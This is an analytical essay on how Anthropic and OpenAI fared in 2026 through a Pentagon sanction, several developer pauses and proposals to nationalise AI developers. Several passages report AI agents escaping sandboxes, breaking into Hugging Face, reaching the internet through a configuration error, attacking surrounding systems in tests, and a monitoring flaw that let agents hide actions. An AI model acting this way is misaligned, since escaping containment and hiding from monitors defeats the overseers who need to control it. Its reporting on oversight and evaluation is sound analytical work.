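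After a public backlash, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that prohibited intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using data bought from commercial brokers, one of Amodei's main concerns. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Google's reported terms are weaker because they give it no right to veto lawful government decisions.

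There is little public evidence on how well the replacements performed. Reuters reported in March that some Pentagon staff and contractors were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. This is weak evidence about quality, because people often dislike changing tools. The government's own behaviour is stronger evidence. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" three days before he sanctioned the company, and then asked for up to six more months of service. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, the NSA reportedly began using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so even the department that had called Anthropic a threat had not fully replaced its models.

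### Why Anthropic kept growing

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects its recent sales over a full year, was $14 billion in February. It passed $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. The sanction did not stop the company's growth, though the company might have grown faster without it.

The Pentagon was a small customer. The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. By Epoch AI's estimate of the company's costs, that would have paid for about one day of its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also earned defence revenue from sales through contractors. It told the court that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the reduction were $3 billion, it would equal about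 6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May.

Those estimates assumed that the whole sanction would stay in force, but it was fully in force for only four weeks. In that time, more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the risks of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had suffered little harm, but Lin replied that her injunction had held off the damage. The figures from April and May are therefore good evidence about a narrow sanction, but not about the wider one that Hegseth announced.

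Growth between February and early April is more informative, since the full sanction was in force for much of that time. Companies were buying AI coding tools quickly, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so it could give the capacity a lost customer had used to another customer.

The dispute also won Anthropic public support. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. This new support probably explains only a little of Anthropic's revenue growth, because the company earns most of its money from businesses. The public reaction may have mattered more to OpenAI, which revised its contract two days later.

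### What moved, and what did not

For the Pentagon's classified work, the replacement share was probably close to 1, apart from the continued use of Mythos. But that work was a small part of what Anthropic does. If it accounted for 1% of the harm risked by Anthropic's activity, and rivals three times as dangerous took over all of it, total harm would rise by 2%. Military work may be much more dangerous per dollar than writing software, so its share of the harm could be above 1%, but we can't tell from revenue.

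The added danger depends on which of Anthropic's successors the Pentagon uses. OpenAI's grades for precautions are close to Anthropic's and xAI's are much worse, but the Pentagon doesn't publish how it divides classified work among the successors. The contracts do show that the work moved to companies with fewer or weaker limits on use.

The sanction hardly shifted the ability to build frontier models. Anthropic kept its chips, researchers and investors, and announced Mythos less than six weeks after the sanction began. In September its best model was still close behind OpenAI's. Its rivals gained a customer whose contracts were tiny compared with their spending on computing. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic might have hurt the company as badly as losing chips hurt Huawei, but contractors did not follow the ban literally and the court struck it down.

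### Will other developers still set limits?

The larger effect may be on companies the government did not sanction. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment.

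The threat is weaker for a company like Anthropic, which could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, than for a start-up that gets half its revenue from defence work. Google accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, even though it doesn't depend on the Pentagon. That doesn't prove the sanction frightened Google, which may have wanted the work anyway. OpenAI's revision suggests that customers and employees can push companies the other way, at least while the public is paying attention.

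The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage precautions. Katsas treated training a model to refuse tasks as a form of manipulation, and the refusals at the CDC came from a commercial model with Anthropic's ordinary safeguards. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less, even when a request is dangerous. If several developers did so, the sanction would make the remaining companies less careful even if no work moved to them. Developers can limit this effect by building a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and keeping the safeguards on the model that everyone else uses.

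## What happened when leading developers halted work in 2026?

The sanction lost Anthropic some customers but did not affect its research. Other events in 2026 interrupted research or releases at both Anthropic and OpenAI, giving rivals the kind of opening the power-vacuum argument describes.

| Halt | Dates and length | Who decided | What stopped | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back | February to June, about four months | Anthropic | Release | Closed much of the gap, by Amodei's account |
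| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | Mid-2026, about 18 days | US government | Use of both models | Unknown |
| Pause after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI | Some training and testing of its latest models | Meta reportedly sped up |
| September pause | 20 September to 1 October, 11 days | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
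| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | From 28 September, open-ended | OpenAI | Release | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| Next Claude model delayed | November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | OpenAI proposed shared limits |
| New frontier models held back | Announced 30 November, open-ended | Anthropic | General release | Too early to tell |

### The halt a government required

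Only the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was compulsory. The US government imposed it through export controls, apparently because of the models' hacking ability. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the Trump administration had tried, on national security grounds, to restrict who could use AI models built for cybersecurity work.

This suspension was more like Italy's ban on ChatGPT than a pause in training. Customers lost two products at once, while Anthropic kept its staff and chips. Unlike the Italians in 2023, these customers had several good alternatives from rivals, though they could presumably also fall back on Anthropic's older models. There is little public evidence on how many switched. Such evidence would be useful because no other halt that year gave customers such a direct reason to leave.

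Politicians had less to do with the other halts. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to stop developing AI, but a single senator can't order companies to stop.

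### Mythos and the lost lead

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. In his November essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

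This halt supports the power-vacuum argument more than any other in 2026, but a developer's lead shrinks during a hold even if its rivals advance at their normal speed. Capability shifted to those rivals only if they advanced faster than they would have with Mythos on sale, and Amodei's statement doesn't imply that they did.

There are reasons to doubt that holding back Mythos shifted capability to less careful developers. The model was already finished, so Anthropic's researchers could keep using it and working on the next one. Outside Anthropic, the NSA reportedly began using Mythos in April. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, so customers as a whole were not leaving. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but the company had little spare computing capacity to serve more people.

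The hold may even have slowed the followers, because they couldn't buy access to the model and train on its outputs. Any slowdown was probably modest, since the best open-weight model that June was closer to the frontier in AISI's hacking tests than its predecessors had been.

By holding back Mythos, Anthropic gave up its lead in exchange for time. As long as no rival sold a model as good at hacking, criminals who couldn't get Mythos couldn't buy an equivalent elsewhere. The replacement share for criminal hacking therefore began near 0 and would have risen as rivals caught up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, "including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities". A hold like this does most of its good early, and a company that continues it after rivals catch up loses sales while preventing little misuse.

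Amodei's estimate is also hard to check, because outsiders can't compare the February version of Mythos with whatever OpenAI and Google had in-house at the time. He made the estimate months after the event, and it makes his company look good. A lead of several months would be unusually long, at least by the standard of released models.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it had immediately shut down research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and let each one resume once engineers had secured it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards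 for good results.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and it kept much of the Astra work paused until it met stricter security rules. OpenAI delayed the largest planned RL run until 28 August. It was still holding back some small experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing progress on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos, but OpenAI was interrupting development.

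OpenAI continued smaller training runs and kept offering its products to customers, according to Fortune (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

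The visible effect of the pause was a delay of some weeks to Astra's release, as Fortune reported on 1 September. Astra still led Epoch AI's index that month. People used Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some of the people it turned away probably went to a rival, but the pause had little to do with that, because OpenAI turned them away for lack of chips.

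Meta may have sped up while OpenAI paused, but there is little evidence that it was reacting to the pause. The trade publication PYMNTS ran its story under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but a company that is behind has reason to hurry whatever the leader does. Rivals heard about the Astra pause on 7 August and about the wider training pause on 18 August, after its two weeks were over, so Meta could hardly have planned around the wider pause.

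OpenAI's new precautions may slow it more than the pause did. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work being monitored. If it monitored all of its research this way, the same chips would do about 17% less research, and on Gan's square-root assumption OpenAI would work about 9% more slowly. Over a year it would lose four and a half weeks, more than double the two-week pause. The actual loss is smaller, since only some of the work needs monitoring. But a rival without such monitoring keeps the advantage year after year.

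OpenAI did benefit from the delay. In tests designed to elicit attacks on surrounding systems, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted them 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the pause. Another OpenAI model escaped about three weeks after the largest training run restarted.

### Eleven days in September

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

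During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So some of the flaws also affected people outside OpenAI.

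Two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It must have trained the model earlier, so the release can't have been a response, and 11 days is too short for any rival to train a new model. OpenAI still felt vulnerable to competitors. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

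Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could matter more to customers, because it kept a finished or nearly finished product off the market. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had almost certainly begun training well before OpenAI shelved its model, because the first launch came less than three weeks afterwards. It could still have brought its launch dates forward to exploit OpenAI's gap. Google also had a reason to speed up that was unrelated to its rivals.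 In September one of its staff, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI.

Even so, the Gemini 4 models did not push OpenAI and Anthropic out of the top places on Epoch AI's index.

### Anthropic's delay, told twice

Anthropic told investors about its pretraining delay before announcing it to the public. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, it said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. It listed the delay among its risk factors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches reports. Companies list many risks they don't expect to materialise, so the warning shows only that Anthropic thought it might fall behind.

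On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei published the dates. According to StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was acting "proactively". He also announced a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse, and said the pretraining delay would continue past January if the safety work wasn't good enough by then. Scripps News quotes him as saying setbacks to internal and commercial launches had caused "costly delays".

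A six-week halt also sets a developer back further than it used to. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If so, Anthropic could now lose as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve the year before. A rival speeding up at the same rate also gains ground more quickly.

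But the delay can't have caused any customers to switch developers by the end of November, because Anthropic had not started to train the model and customers could not have used it for months even without a delay. The hold on releases could affect customers sooner, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its newest products were only three weeks old when Amodei announced the hold.

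Spending on Google's models through OpenRouter reportedly rose in November, but this is weak evidence that customers left Anthropic. The claim is based on a single day's data, and the rise followed the launch of a new Google product. Developers try new models whether or not a competitor has paused. A useful comparison would need several weeks of data from before and after the announcement, and would have to separate the customers Anthropic lost from those other companies lost.

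The stock market is no better a guide, because investors' views of a six-week delay are very hard to separate from everything else that moved the share price. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement, but MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that same day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Anthropic's value had also fallen by about a third since its first day of trading, to around $1.3 trillion, while AI shares in general were falling.

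### Did rivals hold back too?

Several leading companies quickly agreed that they should slow down. Before Amodei's September essay, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui reported that agreement could be difficult. In the essay, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among them.

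OpenAI matched the one commitment Anthropic made on its own, to let independent evaluators work inside the company (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Hosting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a developer than a delay. On 14 September, Altman wrote that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He did accept that OpenAI would move more slowly than it could, and said the company now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable.

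OpenAI paused six days later because its own model had escaped, not to follow another company's example. It did not announce a matching delay on 30 November, the day Amodei announced his. Altman and Brockman instead proposed industry standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also promised to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though rivals could learn from it. If they do, Anthropic will have a better idea of how fast its main competitor is moving, which would help either company decide whether it can risk waiting.

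Amodei believes that good practices spread partly through recruitment. He wrote that when people choose Anthropic over another company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He claims that after a few people do this, the company nearly always takes more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz finds the idea appealing but suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Anthropic is also trying to build the most capable AI, which Mowshowitz thinks encourages others to race. He thinks it could influence them nearly as well from second place.

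Governments were less supportive than the companies. President Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A rival that wanted to continue its work therefore had political support in both countries.

The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that sorts two-player races into four kinds, including one in which both players pause and one in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits neither of these very well. Rivals kept releasing models at a brisk pace, but the available evidence doesn't show that any of them sped up because a competitor had stopped. In the KU Leuven model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but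 not if its chip supply is cut. Gan's developers respond to danger in a similar way.

### How large an effect could anyone have seen?

These halts were short enough that even a real shift might not show up in the data. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If a developer stopped all progress for the length of each halt, it would lose the following amounts:

| Halt | Length | Most that the developer could lose |
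|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, November to January | 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | 4 months | 4.7 points, for released models only |

All but the last are smaller than the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 in September. A rival would gain even less. If it had worked 10% faster for the whole four months that Anthropic held back Mythos, it would have gained less than half a point.

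Developers were also speeding up for other reasons. METR's researchers thought much of Anthropic's acceleration came from the help of AI, and Google's staff reported signs of the same thing. So a rival that sped up in the autumn of 2026 might have done so even if no developer had halted work. The lack of a visible shift therefore rules out a dramatic one, such as Google taking over OpenAI's position in September, but not a gain of a few weeks.

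None of the voluntary halts freed many chips or researchers, because Anthropic and OpenAI used both for other work. A halt that lasted a year or cost a developer its revenue would make far more of both available to rivals, and the events of 2026 are a poor guide to its effects.

### Checking a pause from outside

Sceptics question whether outsiders can verify the pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The author accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a company could plan a generous starting date and then present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice.

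OpenAI was vague about its timing too. When it announced its slowdown in August, it didn't answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which summarises a Guardian report. It later published the restart date for its largest run, but OpenAI is the only source for that date.

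Halts to a release are easier to confirm than halts to training. Customers know whether they can use Fable 5, but according to The New Indian Express, a data centre that is training a model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. The newspaper compares this problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

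Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader gains from any agreement that keeps competitors in their current order, and a company about to list its shares gains from a reputation for building powerful products responsibly. These motives would explain why Anthropic talks about slowing down but not why it would actually give up six weeks, which makes it more important to check whether it did.

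AI developers have begun to give outside reviewers access. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported in October. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could in principle check training logs and confirm a pause. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

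Rivals need evidence that a pause is real more than the public does, because they have little reason to match a pause they can't verify. Researchers have the same difficulty verifying the halts of 2026, so if they find no change among rivals, they can't tell whether a pause had no effect or never happened.

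## What would nationalising a leading developer do to the rest of the field?

The developers that halted voluntarily in 2026 kept their staff and chips. A government that nationalised one would want to keep them too, but it would probably carry on the work instead of stopping it. The break-even test then needs another term. If the state continues a fraction *k* of the developer's activity, and each unit risks *m* times as much harm in the state's hands as it did before, then:

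net change in harm = *H* × (*k* × *m* + *r* × *d* − 1)

Suppose the state keeps 90% of the company's work going, and rivals twice as dangerous as the company was take over the other 10%. Total harm rises by 10% if the state is as dangerous as the company was, and falls by 8% if it is 20% less dangerous. If the state is 30% more dangerous, harm rises by 37%, and most of that increase comes from the state's own work.

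A government can direct a company without owning it, take over one company, or merge several into a state project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats these as points on a scale and argues that ownership matters less than who holds the models, who can use them and who decides on their release.

### Government shares

The proposals closest to becoming policy in 2026 involved shares. According to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of the big AI companies. President Trump said he would look into a "partnership with the American public", and officials held early talks with companies, including OpenAI, about giving up shares voluntarily. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar,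 called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

If a government takes a small stake without votes, the developer keeps its staff, chips and customers, so rivals gain almost nothing. A large stake could make the government less willing to intervene, because it would share the losses. Anthropic was valued at about $1.3 trillion in late November, so half the company would be worth $650 billion. If the government owned that half and ordered a halt that cut the share price by a fifth, its stake would lose $130 billion in value.

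### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that Title I, the Act's main source of compulsion, gives the president two kinds of power. He can move government orders to the front of a company's queue, which is routine in defence procurement. He can also make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. The government used this wider power to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has otherwise barely used it. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended the Act through September 2026.

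President Biden had applied the Defense Production Act to AI in 2023, but only to make developers report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth's threat of 24 February 2026 went much further. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials told Amodei that they could use the Act to take Anthropic's software without its agreement.

Rozenshtein distinguishes two things that the Pentagon might have demanded:

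- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could say that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could say that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.
- **A retrained Claude that no longer refuses.** This looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand one. Forcing a company to change what its model will say could also violate the First Amendment.

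A company that ignored such an order would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go to court immediately. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Hegseth chose the supply-chain-risk designation instead, and no court ruled on the threat.

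An order that changed only the contract would probably have shifted little capability to rivals, because Anthropic would have kept its researchers, chips and other customers. A very large priority order, though, could have delayed service to some of those customers and led them to go elsewhere.

Forced retraining could do more damage. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, imagines a company that delivers the retrained model but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and brings security clearances and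 paperwork. By the end, the government has "control over a company that is no longer at the frontier", and the customers and researchers have gone to competitors, foreign companies or open-weight projects.

jhallard says that the details are invented. The financial part looks less convincing after what happened to Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing through four weeks of the full sanction. The part about researchers is still untested, because the government never ordered retraining. It also depends on their having somewhere better to go. If the government gave every American developer the same order, an engineer who objected could not escape it by joining a domestic rival.

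The allocation power could also let the government choose the successor. It might take data centres from an uncooperative developer and assign them to a willing one. In jhallard's view, a developer with the skills could put them to use within weeks. In February 2026 xAI was willing before OpenAI or Google, and its grades for precautions are among the lowest. An official who chose a developer for its obedience could therefore cause the transfer that the power-vacuum argument warns of, possibly with a higher replacement share than the market would have reached.

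### Taking over one company

A government can seize a company's computers and contracts, but it can't make the staff stay or work hard. Whether they do depends largely on how the government treats them, as the case of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, shows.

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976. It compensated the foreign owners and made their local subsidiaries part of PDVSA, the state oil company. The managers and engineers were nearly all Venezuelans, and most of them stayed.

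In December 2002 much of PDVSA's staff joined a strike to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people, more than 40% of the workforce, including many of the most experienced engineers. The company restored most of its production within months, but independent estimates suggest output never fully recovered.

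The government kept the dismissed engineers out of other oil jobs in Venezuela, so many went to Colombia, Canada, Mexico and the Gulf. Former PDVSA executives ran Pacific Rubiales, which developed heavy-oil fields in Colombia. Colombia's oil output rose from about 530,000 barrels a day in 2005 to about 1 million in 2013. High oil prices, better security and more generous licences also helped, and nobody can say how much the exiles contributed to the growth.

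Skills did move to rivals, but there is little sign that the rivals were less careful. PDVSA itself may have become less careful. In 2012 an explosion at its Amuay refinery killed more than 40 people. Critics blamed poor maintenance and the loss of expertise, while the government alleged sabotage.

The state took ownership of PDVSA in 1976 and the exodus came 27 years later, so the dismissals are more to blame than state ownership. AI researchers would find it easier to leave than PDVSA's engineers did, since many are already rich and could join a competitor in the same city. To keep them, a government would have to do as Venezuela did in 1976 and compensate shareholders, who in this case include the staff, and leave most managers alone.

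Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for expropriation without a bailout. If that also wiped out employees' shares, they would lose one of their main reasons to stay. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control, but only if they fail financially, which makes driving staff away less of a risk. A bankrupt developer's chips and researchers would go elsewhere anyway, so a takeover could reduce how many reached rivals.

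If the state took over a healthy developer and left the others private, the others would keep racing, and the state would be both their competitor and their regulator. The state could give its own company the best access to chips, power and contracts. jhallard thinks a favoured company would drive others out of the market and then slow down for lack of competition, which would shrink the American lead. But rivals with as many business customers as Anthropic don't need the government's contracts.

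### Merging the developers into one project

Merging every leading American developer into one national project would absorb domestic rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers working at a secure site. He expected companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as contractors in a joint venture with the Pentagon and the cloud providers, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon now.

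Aschenbrenner's main argument is that no private company can protect its models against a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. He thinks protecting them will take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. If China steals the most capable model, the precautions of the company that trained it no longer matter.

His second argument is about who should command AI far more capable than people. Such AI would be a weapon, and he finds it absurd to leave it under the control of a chief executive or a nonprofit board. Governments have courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, while AI companies' special governance structures, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested". A single project could also give up some of its lead to work on safety without first persuading competitors to do the same. *America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris,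 2025) investigated both problems and what such a project would need, from secure hardware to a chain of command.

Gan's model partly supports the point about giving up a lead. In the model, a single project with no rival would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.25% of the hazard, while three racing developers would require 8.3%. A project with one equal rival, in China for example, would require 4.25%. Merging the American companies would therefore remove only about half of the pressure to hurry if such a rival remained.

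In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, tentatively argues against merging Western AGI projects into one. It accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies and probably improve security. However, the government could secure several projects too, or make them secure themselves. A single project would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

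Forethought's chief objection is that merging developers into one project would concentrate so much power. Competing developers have the expertise to examine one another's models, and a reason to publicise what they find. They gain customers by being more trustworthy, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. If they merged, fewer outsiders could tell whether someone had secretly trained the project's AI to be loyal to a faction. Congress could put legal checks on the project, but the people running it could later weaken or ignore them, whereas a company can't decide to have no competitors.

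The events of 2026 weaken this objection somewhat. Competition did not stop the leading companies from loosening their promises to pause, although OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not been entirely accurate either. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

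### The atomic programme in 1946

The US atomic bomb programme is the usual model for an AI project. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the army handed the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947. About 44,000 people moved with it, some 38,000 of them employed by contractors. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 during the war, but it shrank mainly because construction finished and the war ended. The handover disrupted little, since the University of California kept running the Los Alamos laboratory and industrial companies kept running the plants. The stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to about 300 in 1950.

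No private rival gained, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb, and private companies could not own such material until 1964. A merged AI project would need a similar law against private training of frontier models. Otherwise, its former employees could start new companies.

The Act did not stop other countries from building bombs. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, tested one in August 1949. The Act also barred the United States from sharing most atomic information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Britain decided in January 1947 to make its own and tested one in 1952. It might have wanted one anyway, but the secrecy rules gave it less reason to rely on Washington.

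The precedent is little evidence of how a private workforce would react to a takeover, because the government had owned this programme from the start. The programme also had no customers who could go elsewhere.

### How foreign governments might respond

China's reaction could cancel much of the gain from a merger. If the speed of progress scales with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, three equal developers that pooled their chips would work about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. If China kept its old pace, a seven-month American lead would grow after a year to nearly 16 months of progress at that pace, which would leave more room for caution. If China also merged three equal developers, the lead would stay at seven months of old-pace progress, which China could cover in about four months at its new speed. Forethought expects that China would try to speed up and put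 more effort into stealing models. China might even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing probably would not respond by seizing companies. The Chinese state already steers them through licences, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and a takeover could drive away the engineers it needs. The state might act more forcefully if an American developer crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depended on companies whose interests differed from its own.

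Customers abroad could respond faster than governments. The suspension of Fable 5 showed them that the US government could withdraw an American model without warning, and the Cairo Review argues that such episodes make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, since nobody can switch them off. A full takeover would presumably increase that appeal. India, the EU and the Gulf states are already putting public money into AI or its infrastructure, according to Kalash. American allies that lost access might build more of their own AI, as Britain built its own atomic bomb.

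### Is the state the less careful actor?

The US government gave evidence for both answers within a few months, because it was less restrictive than Anthropic about its own use of AI and more cautious about everyone else's. The Pentagon first demanded fewer limits on Claude. That summer, officials took Fable 5 off the market because they believed users could get around its safeguards, though Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify this.

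The atomic programme's record is similarly mixed. No American weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission and the military conducted about 100 open-air tests in Nevada, while the commission assured people living downwind that they were safe. Congress later compensated many who developed cancer. The commission also promoted nuclear power while regulating it, until Congress split it up in the 1970s. A state AI project that judged its own safety would have the same conflict of interest.

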